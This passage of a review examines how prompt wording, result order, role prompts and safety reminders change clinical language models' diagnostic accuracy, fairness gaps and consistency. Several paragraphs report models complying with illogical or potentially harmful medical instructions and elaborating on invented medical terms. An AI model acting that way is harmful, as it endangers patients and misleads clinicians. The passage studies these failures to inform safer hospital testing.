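Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues paired each medical model with a general one: Clinical Camel with Llama 2 13B, Asclepius with Llama 2 7B, and MedAlpaca with Alpaca. Their abstract describes the medical models as "especially brittle", but the averages only partly support this. Clinical Camel's performance varied much more than Llama 2 13B's in extraction and about as much in classification. Asclepius varied somewhat less than Llama 2 7B in classification and half as much in extraction. MedAlpaca varied more than Alpaca in classification, but Alpaca was close to guessing on most tasks, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

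The accuracy results are also mixed. Clinical Camel had a lower average AUROC than Llama 2 13B on all ten classification tasks. Asclepius beat Llama 2 7B on five of the ten, and MedAlpaca beat Alpaca, a weak model, on nine. In extraction, Llama 2 7B had the best average of all seven models, ahead of the larger Llama 2 13B.

The researchers suggest that the medical models were trained on the wrong kind of text. Asclepius, for example, was trained on computer-generated clinical notes, whereas real notes contain grammatical errors and undefined abbreviations, such as "Pt", which can mean patient or prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test). This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and it concerns three early models that later medical models have replaced.

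### Differences between the writers

If some clinicians write better prompts than others, a hospital could ask them to write everyone's. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared each instruction with the median instruction for its task and found that only about half the writers beat the median somewhat consistently. Experience with language models did not explain the difference, and some novices did better than experienced users. The experienced users had probably worked mostly with larger commercial models, which may be less sensitive to variations in wording.

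The researchers also ranked the twelve clinicians on each task, from 1 (best) to 12, and took the median rank across the seven models. Expert 7 came first on decision-making and last on alcohol abuse. Expert 6 was in the top five on all five extraction tasks in the ranking, but never ranked above fourth on a classification task. Expert 2 ranked between sixth and tenth on every classification task and second at extracting evidence of coronary artery disease.

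Expert 11 performed well most consistently, ranking between second and fourth on five classification tasks. But four of those tasks used the same set of discharge summaries and asked whether a condition was present or absent, so one good way of wording the question could have worked for all four.

A median rank of 1 or 12 means the instruction came first or last with at least four of the seven models. Some instructions therefore seem to work better in general, at least for these small models. But all the models read the same records, and on the alcohol task their agreement depends on the same three patients. A hospital would do better to test instructions on its own task than to rely on the reputation of whoever wrote them.

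### Gaps between patient groups

The most worrying results concern fairness. For predictions of death in hospital, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for White and non-White patients and for men and women. The table shows the largest gap under any of the twelve instructions for the two models the paper discusses in detail.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
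| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Both models tended to do worse for non-White patients, and Llama 2 7B did worse for women under every instruction. The researchers note that staff may write notes differently for White and Black patients, but also that "non-White" combines very different groups.

The sample is too small to support these numbers. To save computing time, the researchers used only a tenth of the test records, which left 160 patients, 49 of them non-White. In the version of this task that Zhang and colleagues used, 13.2% of patients died. At that rate, about 21 of the 160 would have died, including about six non-White patients if deaths were spread evenly. Each of those six would account for about 0.17 of the group's AUROC, so moving two of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom could produce almost the whole gap of 0.35.

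A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If the true AUROC is 0.75 in every group, a standard approximation with this many deaths gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28 for the measured gap by race and ±0.25 for the gap by sex. Three of the four gaps in the table are within these margins. The fourth, 0.35, is larger, but it is the most extreme result from twelve instructions. Llama 2 7B did worse for women every time, but this adds little evidence of a real gap because all twelve results depend on the same ten or so women who died.

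Zhang and colleagues had a larger sample and measured this uncertainty by resampling their test patients 1,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval for each gap. They counted only statistically significant gaps. Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues give no intervals for their gaps. Running the twelve instructions on the full test set, which has about ten times as many patients, would reduce the margin for race to roughly 0.09.

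Despite this objection, the wording itself did change how the model ranked these patients, because the patients, notes and model stayed the same and the scoring involved no random choice of words. The tasks with 507 records also show large changes. We don't know whether an instruction that was worse for the non-White patients in this sample would also be worse for other non-White patients. A hospital that has checked a prompt for fairness would therefore need to check it again after rewording it, with enough deaths in each group to measure a difference.

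## Diagnosing 2,400 abdominal pain patients under altered instructions

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues mostly had models look for facts in a record. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, gave larger models the harder task of diagnosing patients. They collected the records of 2,400 people who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon).

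The researchers tested five open-weight models built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, all now outdated: Llama 2 Chat, two general models called OASST and WizardLM, and two medical models called Clinical Camel and Meditron. Each ran at 4-bit precision. The researchers could not test GPT-4 because the records come from MIMIC.

To avoid giving away the answer, Hager and colleagues excluded patients whose history already named the disease. They also left out the radiologists' conclusions and blanked any remaining mention of the diagnosis.

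### Two set-ups with the same patients

In the first set-up, called MIMIC-CDM, the model receives only the history of the patient's illness. It must request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans until it is ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In the second, MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"), it receives the history and all the relevant results at once and gives only a diagnosis. Neither prompt lists the four possible diseases.

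| Model | Accuracy when requesting tests | Accuracy with full information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 45.5% | 58.8% |
| OASST | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| WizardLM | 53.9% | 65.1% |

These averages give the four diseases equal weight. They exclude the medical models because Hager and colleagues dropped those models from the later tests after they could not handle the first set-up.

All the experiments on wording and order gave the models full information. The models always chose the most probable token, so the same prompt gave the same answer every time, and any change in accuracy came from the edit to the prompt. When a model has to request its own tests, a reworded instruction could also change which ones it requests, but the study did not measure this.

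### Changing the instruction

The standard system instruction described the model as a medical assistant and asked for a single "final diagnosis of the most severe pathology". The user's turn asked for the "most likely final diagnosis" and presented the case, and the model had to continue the text after "Final Diagnosis:". The study's supplement contains ten altered versions of this prompt, and the article gives the largest percentage-point gain and loss for four of them.

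| Change to the prompt | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| No system or user instruction | +5.1 (Llama 2 Chat, cholecystitis) | −16.0 (Llama 2 Chat, pancreatitis) |
| No medical terms in the system instruction | +6.2 (WizardLM, diverticulitis) | −3.5 (OASST, pancreatitis) |
| "Main diagnosis" | +7.0 (Llama 2 Chat, diverticulitis) | −10.6 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |
| "Primary diagnosis" | +8.7 (Llama 2 Chat, pancreatitis) | −5.2 (WizardLM, cholecystitis) |

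The 16.0-point loss and the 7.0-point gain are the extremes of twelve results (three models and four diseases), so the typical effect was smaller. The loss amounts to about 86 of the 538 pancreatitis patients, and the gain to about 18 of the 257 with diverticulitis. If a fifth of the answers changed, the 95% margin of error would be about ±4 points for the loss and ±5 for the gain. The loss is therefore much stronger evidence of an effect that would recur in other patients.

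When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main" instead of the "final" diagnosis, which they describe as a minor change, they also dropped "most likely" and "of the most severe pathology", so the request was somewhat different. The "main" and "primary" prompts make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in that word, a choice few doctors would expect to matter. WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis was 5.4 points lower with "main" than with "primary", a difference of about 35 patients.

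Some of the measured change may come from scoring. The scoring program counted only the first diagnosis in a reply. Without instructions, a model is not told to give a single diagnosis, and it gets no credit if it lists several with the right one second. The program also accepted "gallbladder infection" for cholecystitis but not "gallstones", which was Meditron's usual answer. Rewording the instructions could therefore lower a score by making the model's answer less specific. The article does not separate these effects from real changes of diagnosis.

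Hager and colleagues also mention in their discussion that performance can vary by 8% to 50% when somebody optimises the instructions. They took this larger figure from *Large language models as optimizers*, by Yang and colleagues, as an example from outside medicine. It is easy to mistake for a clinical result, but it does not describe these 2,400 patients, and it concerns a deliberate search for better prompts, not a doctor happening to choose another word.

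### Changing the order of the test results

Hager and colleagues also kept the instruction fixed and presented the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports in all six possible orders, always after the history. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat, the model that varied most.

| Order after the history | Appendicitis | Cholecystitis | Diverticulitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
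| Examination, laboratory, imaging (standard) | 95.1% | 48.1% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory, examination, imaging | 94.9% | 48.3% | 42.4% | 50.4% |
| Laboratory, imaging, examination | 95.6% | 46.8% | 41.6% | 53.2% |
| Examination, imaging, laboratory | 95.4% | 41.1% | 47.1% | 63.0% |
| Imaging, examination, laboratory | 95.7% | 40.4% | 46.3% | 66.0% |
| Imaging, laboratory, examination | 95.7% | 39.0% | 45.9% | 60.4% |

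The supplement gives two conflicting sets of figures for the standard order. The table uses the set that matches the ranges in the published article. The other set would put cholecystitis at 64%.

The model's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 points, from 48.0% to 66.0%, although it received the same facts each time. OASST and WizardLM varied most on cholecystitis, by 7.9 and 5.4 points respectively. On appendicitis, no model's accuracy varied by more than 0.8 points. These patients were easy to diagnose, since 83% of their radiology reports directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid.

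Llama 2 Chat's accuracy depended mainly on whether the laboratory results came before or after the imaging. When they came after, the model diagnosed more of the pancreatitis cases correctly but fewer of the cholecystitis cases. Pancreatitis shows up in blood levels of pancreatic enzymes, whereas imaging was the most useful test for the other diseases, so the model may have given more weight to what came last. But diverticulitis doesn't fit this explanation, since accuracy on it was also slightly higher when the laboratory results came after the imaging. Unlike Llama 2 Chat, OASST did better on cholecystitis with the laboratory results later.

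### Why the best prompt differed by disease

The way Hager and colleagues measured accuracy probably explains part of this. They calculated accuracy for each disease using only the patients who had it. A model that answered "pancreatitis" every time would score 100% on pancreatitis and 0% on everything else. An edit that makes a model more likely to answer "pancreatitis" will therefore raise its accuracy on that disease and tend to lower it on the others, even if the model is no better at telling them apart.

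The models did confuse the diseases this way. WizardLM found 74% of the pancreatitis cases but only 37% of the cholecystitis cases, and more than a third of the patients it diagnosed with pancreatitis had one of the other three diseases. Removing all instructions had a similar mixed effect on Llama 2 Chat, which did better on cholecystitis and worse on pancreatitis. Hager and colleagues had a good reason for choosing their measure, because the rate of false alarms in a dataset with only four diseases is a poor guide to the rate in a real emergency department.

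Leaving out information could raise accuracy more than reordering it. When the models received only the history and the laboratory results, accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.5 for OASST and 8.6 for WizardLM. With only the history and imaging, accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points for Llama 2 Chat and about 16.5 for WizardLM. Hager and colleagues calculated that choosing the best single type of test for each disease would raise Llama 2 Chat's average by 13.4 points, but a doctor would have to know the diagnosis already to make that choice.

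Hager and colleagues conclude that doctors would have to adjust the order of the results to the disease they suspect. A hospital could instead use one order for all patients. Putting imaging first, laboratory results second and the examination last raised each of the three models' average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 points over the standard order. For Llama 2 Chat, however, this order lowered accuracy on cholecystitis from 48% to 39% while raising it on pancreatitis from 48% to 60%. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss that the model had become less accurate for patients with gallbladder disease.

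### Doctors, formatting errors and two remedies

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients, 20 with each disease, using the full information. Hager and colleagues mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so the doctors would not notice the pattern. Three of the doctors worked in Munich and had two to four years' experience, and the fourth worked in Delaware and had 29 years' experience. On average, the doctors diagnosed 89% of patients correctly, while the five models averaged between 64% and 73%.

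Four doctors are a small sample, and a single patient changes a doctor's score on a disease by 5 points. Still, the gap is far too large for any fixed order to close. On the full dataset, the best order raised Llama 2 Chat's average by only 3.3 points over the standard one.

The models also often broke the required output format. When they had to request tests, they worded a request incorrectly about once every two to four patients, for example writing "Order labs" instead of "Action: Laboratory Tests". About once every two to five patients, they tried to use a tool that did not exist, such as "Consult specialist". The researchers' program still supplied the results if it could interpret a badly worded request, but stricter hospital software might have stopped at the error. When the models were given full information, WizardLM rarely broke the format, but Llama 2 Chat did for almost every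 patient.

Hager and colleagues tried two remedies that needed no further training. The first addressed the models' limit of 4,096 tokens, which included the reply. When a conversation approached this limit, the software asked the model to summarise the results so far. Without these summaries, average accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, but accuracy on diverticulitis fell by 2.7 to 4.7 points.

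The second remedy was to remove all normal laboratory results, which generally improved accuracy, especially on cholecystitis. The models were bad at recognising abnormal results. Given a test result and its normal range, WizardLM correctly labelled only 24% of the high values and OASST 77%. Ordinary software can make that comparison without error. However, doctors use normal results to rule out diseases, so a better model should be able to benefit from them too. The researchers did not report whether either remedy made the models less sensitive to wording or order.

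### Newer models on the same patients

Open-weight models have since become much better at this task. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, ran two newer models on all 2,400 patients and had them request tests. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, reached 83.8% accuracy and GLM-4.5-Air reached 81.2%. The best earlier result they found for an open-weight model was 70.5%, from Gemma 3. OASST averaged 54.9%, or about 60% if every patient counts equally, so Qwen3.5 beat it by at least 23 points by either average.

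The improvement may not be due entirely to the models, because the set-up also changed. A second language model played the patient and answered questions about the history. The result also can't be compared directly with the doctors' 89%, because the doctors saw only 80 of these patients and received all the information at once.

Other scores on this dataset need similar care. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical tests, names the four diseases in its prompt, which turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives OASST's lack of such a list as one reason why their results are hard to compare. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses 1,000 of the full-information cases and has another language model judge the answers. The scoring method may matter less than the list of diseases. When Zhang and colleagues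 scored the same GLM-4.5-Air answers by Hager's matching rules and by a model judge, the two methods agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.95).

The newer models still tended to confuse pancreatitis with cholecystitis, and appendicitis with diverticulitis. Some of these errors may come from the labels. In a related set of 551 patients with seven diseases, Zhang and colleagues describe a patient whose official diagnosis was cholecystitis but whose record also listed pancreatitis as a secondary diagnosis. The model answered "pancreatitis" and got no credit. For a patient like this, a prompt that changes the answer may only change which of the patient's two diseases the model names first.

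Zhang and colleagues did not vary the wording of the instruction or the order of the results, so their higher scores don't show that newer models are less sensitive to prompt changes. They measured how much GLM-4.5-Air's diagnosis varied when they ran the same prompt five times for each of the 551 patients. The model made three errors in the 272 cases where the five diagnoses were most alike, and 49 in the other 279. Agreement between runs could therefore help a hospital decide which cases a doctor should check, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The repeated runs would take about five times as much computation.

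## Telling the model it is a physician, or reminding it of safety

People who write clinical prompts often give the model a role ("You are an experienced physician") or remind it to put the patient's safety first. Neither addition changes the facts about the patient. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested the physician role on small models that run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, which may be all a rural clinic has.

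The five models, which date from 2023 and 2024, are Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Meditron 7B. Meditron's developers trained it on medical papers and guidelines but did not train it to follow instructions. Hariprasad drew 200 questions at random from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, wrote each question in five styles and gave every version to all five models, which produced 15,000 replies. As in the abdominal pain study, the models always generated the most probable token.

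The table shows how the styles differed on MedQA, based on an abridged example in the paper.

| Style | Role in the prompt | Request for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | "Answer with only the option letter" |
| Formal | "a medical expert" | "Respond with only the letter" |
| Simplified | None | "Reply with just A, B, C, or D" |
| Physician | "a physician taking a medical licensing exam" | "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):" |
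| Direct | None | "State only the letter" |

The physician role came at the start of the same text as the question, and the paper mentions no separate system instruction. The formal style also assigns a role, so comparing the five styles doesn't isolate the effect of assigning one.

### Accuracy under the physician role

The paper's results are more mixed than Hariprasad's report that the physician role reduced accuracy for all models on all tests. Hariprasad concludes that such prompts "should be avoided in healthcare AI applications". The table gives accuracy in percent for the four instruction-trained models.

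| Test | Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Physician | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Phi-3 Mini | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| MedQA | Gemma 2 2B | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| MedQA | Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| MedMCQA | Phi-3 Mini | 52.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
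| MedMCQA | Gemma 2 2B | 42.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| MedMCQA | Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| PubMedQA | Phi-3 Mini | 42.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 31.0 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.5 | 51.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | Gemma 2 2B | 28.0 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 30.5 |
| PubMedQA | Mistral 7B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 45.5 |

The physician style was the worst or joint worst in eight of the twelve rows. But it gave Llama 3.2 its best PubMedQA score, by only one question over the simplified style. Phi-3 Mini scored 16.5 points higher on PubMedQA with the physician style than with the direct style, which was its worst there. Hariprasad softened the advice in the abstract submitted to a medical informatics journal, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Clinical Question Answering* (2026), writing only that role prompts "may reduce reliability". The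 abstract still describes the loss of accuracy as consistent across all models and tests.

Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. If a fifth of the 200 questions switched between right and wrong from one style to another, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about ±6 points. Compared with the original style, the physician style lowered accuracy by more than that in four rows (Phi-3 Mini and Mistral on MedQA, and Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 on MedMCQA) and never raised it by that much. Hariprasad tested the differences between models for statistical significance, but not the differences between styles.

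Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 48.0% with the direct style to 26.5% when the prompt told it that it was a physician, a drop too large to be due to chance. Hariprasad suggests that having to simulate a clinician while solving the problem draws a small model away from the medical reasoning. But the formal style also told Phi-3 Mini that it was a medical expert, and it scored 44.5%, the same as with the original style. The formal prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, while the physician prompt, at least in its abridged form, did not.

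That difference matters because Hariprasad capped every reply at 10 tokens. A program took the first A, B, C or D that stood alone in the reply, and marked the reply as unreadable if there was none. In both of the paper's worked examples, the reply to the physician prompt opened with "The correct answer is" and reached the letter just before the limit. A slightly longer opening would have reached the limit before the letter appeared. The program could also misread a reply, since it would count "A patient with these symptoms" as the answer A.

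Hariprasad reports the total number of unreadable replies for each model and test but doesn't break it down by prompt style. Phi-3 Mini gave 105 unreadable replies out of 1,000 on MedQA. If these were spread equally across the styles, the model's accuracy on its readable replies to the physician prompt would be about 30%. If all 105 came from the physician prompt, it would be 56% (53 of 95), higher than with any other style. Hariprasad writes that Phi-3 Mini's failures appear to depend on the style, so an equal spread is unlikely. We can't tell from the totals whether the role made the model worse at medicine or only made its replies longer.

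The same uncertainty affects Mistral on MedQA. If all of its about 47 unreadable replies came from the physician prompt, its accuracy on the readable replies to that prompt would be 44%, close to its 45.5% with the original style.

Phi-3 Mini had no unreadable replies on PubMedQA, where the physician style beat the original and direct styles but trailed the other two. This fits the idea that the reply limit caused much of the loss on the other tests, but it doesn't prove it, because PubMedQA is a different kind of task. Rerunning the physician prompt with a limit of a few hundred tokens would be an easy way to test this.

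Asking for an answer letter can make a large difference for a model without instruction training, such as Meditron. It got 4.0% right on MedQA with the original style and 26.5% to 30.5% with the others. On PubMedQA, 99% of its replies were unreadable.

### The same wrong answer five times

Hariprasad also measured consistency, meaning how often a model gave the same answer to a question across the five styles:

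C = (1/5) × Σ 1[rᵢ = r̂]

Here r₁ to r₅ are the five answers, r̂ is the most common one, and 1[rᵢ = r̂] is 1 when rᵢ matches r̂ and 0 otherwise. If a model answers A, B, B, B, A, the most common answer is B and the consistency is 3/5, or 0.60. The most common answer also counts as the model's overall answer to that question.

A model that picked one of four letters at random each time would average a consistency score of about 0.50, because some letters would repeat by chance. Unreadable replies evidently count as disagreement, since Meditron scored only 0.010 on PubMedQA, where nearly all its replies failed in the same way. Phi-3 Mini had the lowest consistency on MedQA, at 0.698. If all its unreadable replies had matched its most common answer, its score would have been about 0.80, similar to Mistral's. Some of its apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the reply limit.

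Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on MedQA (0.888) and MedMCQA (0.851), and its slight lead on PubMedQA (0.845) was not statistically significant. But it had the lowest overall accuracy of the instruction-trained models on all three tests (40.0%, 43.5% and 33.0%).

In one MedQA question, a 38-year-old woman has chest pain that wakes her at night, comes on at random times during the day and goes away by itself. This suggests Prinzmetal angina, a spasm of the heart's arteries. Doctors treat it with nitrates and calcium channel blockers rather than beta-blockers, and the right answer is the nitrate isosorbide dinitrate. Gemma 2 chose the beta-blocker propranolol in all five styles. Someone who checked the answer by rephrasing the question would have become more confident in the wrong drug.

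Gemma 2 gave the same answer in all five styles on 127 of the 200 MedQA questions. That answer was wrong on 77 of them and right on 50 (39%). On the other 73 questions, its most common answer was right 30 times (41%). This model was therefore no more likely to be correct when its answers agreed across styles.

This result differs from GLM-4.5-Air's on the abdominal pain cases, where diagnoses were safer when repeated runs agreed. GLM-4.5-Air was far more accurate, and that test repeated one prompt instead of changing its wording. A hospital that wants to use disagreement as a warning sign would have to check that agreement predicts correct answers for its own model.

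Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 may have acquired fixed response biases, such as favoring certain option positions, from the larger model whose output Google used to train it. The experiment could not test this because it kept the options in one order.

### Roles in the system instruction

In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) put the role in the system instruction, where a hospital would normally place it, and changed only the sentence "You are a {persona}". They tested five medical open-weight models: MedGemma 27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models decided whether a patient should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. The cases were 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 routine cases.

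Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy on the emergency patients by about 20 points and lowered it on the routine cases by about 10. The role may have made the models choose emergency care more often, which would help with suspected strokes and hurt with minor complaints, so the gain doesn't necessarily show better judgement. Hager's pancreatitis results had the same weakness. In a clinic that sees both kinds of patient, the emergency role could lead to more unnecessary hospital visits.

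Abdullahi and colleagues also compared a "bold" with a "cautious" emergency physician persona. The adjective is an unreliable way to control how much risk a model takes. With the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT models, the cautious persona recommended emergency care more often, as expected (in the larger model, 72% of cases against 69% for the bold one). With MedGemma and the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT, the bold persona did so more often.

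Assigning a role can also make a model's written answer match the option it gives the highest probability less often. On the routine cases, agreement between the two fell by about 20 points for some of the smaller models. Whether a role appears to help can therefore depend on whether researchers score the written answer or the most probable option.

Research outside medicine has also found that expert roles can lower accuracy, at least on tests of knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a brief expert role lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a detailed one lowered it to 66.3%. The effect varied greatly between models. With a role matched to the subject, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for Mistral 7B and by 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.4% to 46.3%.

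The role probably disturbed how Llama gave its answers rather than what it knew, because its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The average across all twelve roles in the study, most of them unrelated to the question, was 49.1%, so the kind of expertise made little difference. Emptying the system instruction without adding a role had already lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points.

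Hu and colleagues also moved the role between the system instruction and the user's text. The placement mattered for Llama but made very little difference for Qwen or Mixtral. Depending on the model, a role prompt tested in one position may therefore need retesting in the other.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the description of the role could lower it by almost 30 points. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared replies to 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small differences overall, with the best results for roles in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. However, language models graded those replies, and they may give higher scores to professional vocabulary whether or not the advice is better.

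### Reminders about safety

A role leaves the model to infer how such a person would behave, while a safety reminder can name the behaviour directly. Hu and colleagues tested a "safety monitor" role, which falls between the two, on requests written to bypass a model's safety training. The share of requests the model refused rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. But two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output refused almost none of the requests under any role. Hu and colleagues attribute this to that training, which lacked safety examples and erased the original models' tendency to refuse. Some Chinese hospitals run larger models from the same series.

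In 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested a warning against false information. They gave six models 300 invented cases containing made-up medical terms, and the models often elaborated on these terms as if they were real. The warning was a single sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the information might be inaccurate (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*). It cut the average rate of these errors from 66% to 44%, according to Medical Economics (2025).

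More specific instructions can work better. Mass General Brigham's *large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes an experiment in which models were asked to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because of new side effects. The two are the same drug. GPT models complied every time, and even the most resistant Llama model did so in 42% of cases. When the researchers both invited the models to reject illogical requests and asked them to recall the medical facts first, the GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases, and the Llama models improved too.

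The largest test of safety reminders appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. A team led by Mount Sinai gave 20 open-weight models instructions that could harm a patient and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions (Nordqvist, 2026, *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*). Short reminders encouraged the models to verify a request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. With the reminders, potentially harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, so about six in ten remained. Nineteen of the 20 models made fewer of these choices.

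The study produced more than 10 million outputs, or over 800 for each case and model, but it had only 601 cases. Of these, 501 were variations on 50 templates and 100 came from MIMIC hospital records. Running the same cases repeatedly gives a precise figure for those cases, but it doesn't show how well a reminder would work in situations the templates leave out. Results also differed between the template cases and the hospital records, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same 6.5-point improvement. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, not an estimate of risk in clinical use.

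A reminder could also make a model object to safe instructions. Doctors who have to confirm every routine order may start to ignore its warnings, so a hospital would need to include safe instructions in its test and count how often the model objects to them.

A single safe answer is also not enough to approve a prompt. The team ran each prompt ten times, and all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of these groups of runs. Some of the remaining groups contained both safe and potentially harmful choices, so a hospital that ran each case only once could approve a prompt that would fail on the next run.

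## Answer order, examples and step-by-step reasoning in MedGemma

Adding solved examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning are two of the most common ways to improve a prompt. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested both on MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 that Google released in 2025, at 4 and 27 billion parameters. They report that both made the model less accurate, and that it changed its answer to most questions when they reordered the options. Several numbers in the paper contradict each other, and the headline results on option order probably come from a scoring mistake.

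### Five prompts for the same questions

The 4-billion-parameter model answered all 4,183 questions in MedMCQA's validation set under five prompts, always choosing the most probable token. The table shows its accuracy and how often it answered A.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers that were A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for the letter | 47.6% | 45.9% |
| Question and options, no instruction | 43.0% | 41.2% |
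| Chain-of-thought | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Three solved examples, with reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% |
| Three solved examples, direct | 35.7% | 76.0% |

A program that always answered A would score 32.2%, only 3.5 points below MedGemma with direct few-shot examples. The examples seem to have made the model favour one letter, but the paper doesn't print them, so we can't check whether A was the answer to most of them. The main text says the researchers curated the examples, while the appendix says they drew them at random.

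Sadanandan and Behzadan list further conditions that could have settled this, including examples with balanced answer letters and examples in a different order, but they give no scores for them. Su and colleagues found that the characters separating the examples can also affect accuracy. The 11.9-point loss comes from one set of three examples, so it is weak evidence against few-shot prompting in general.

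The paper also gives each prompt a position bias score, which compares how often the model chose each letter with how often that letter was the correct answer. The reported score for direct few-shot examples is 0.472, but the maximum possible under the paper's own formula is 0.39 for these questions, so the letter shares in the table are easier to trust.

### Reasoning that ran out of room

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. It turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. These counts imply an accuracy of 54.1% without chain-of-thought and 48.4% with it, about 6 points above the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. When the prompt contained solved examples, adding reasoning raised accuracy by 5.1 points.

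The researchers capped each reply at 256 tokens, and their program took the first valid letter it found. In one of their examples, a 6-month-old has a thick white patch inside the cheek that leaves a red area when rubbed, and the right answer is D, candidiasis. When asked directly, MedGemma answered D. When asked to analyse each option, it began with "A) Tuberculosis", described that as rare in children, went on to B, and reached the limit before giving a final answer, so the program recorded A.

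The recorded A was probably only the label of the first option the model discussed, although Sadanandan and Behzadan present this as a case of the model reasoning its way to the wrong answer. The low rate of unreadable replies (2.1% with chain-of-thought prompting) does not rule out this kind of recording error, because a reply like this one counts as readable.

Other failures look more like real errors. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. In another case, it chose allopurinol for an acute gout attack after describing colchicine as effective for flares. The paper does not show how many of the 750 lost answers were errors of this kind and how many were unfinished replies.

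Google's results suggest that reasoning did not have to lower the score this much. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.7% on MedMCQA, also on 4,183 questions, when prompted to reason step by step. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, used the same wording on 1,000 MedMCQA questions and got 57.8%. Their sample may have been slightly easier because they left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as "all of the following except".

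Both scores are at least 13 points above Sadanandan and Behzadan's chain-of-thought result. Unreadable replies were too rare to explain the gap. The 256-token limit and the first-letter rule could explain much of it, because Google's prompt includes an instruction to end with "Final Answer:" and a letter in parentheses, which a program can easily distinguish from a letter in the reasoning.

But Google's score is also 8 points above the direct prompt's 47.6%, which the limit can't have lowered because a one-letter reply never reaches it. MedGemma may benefit from reasoning when it has room to finish. The chat template is another possible cause. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't mention using one, and they write that they used the "default system prompt", although Gemma 3 models have no separate place for a system prompt. Neither Google nor Cocchieri and colleagues tested MedGemma with a direct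 prompt, so there is still no fair comparison of direct and step-by-step prompts.

According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google's figures also come from prompts that its staff optimised by hand, and changes to prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores. A hospital that writes its own prompt shouldn't assume it will get the published accuracy.

### Taking the answer from the probabilities

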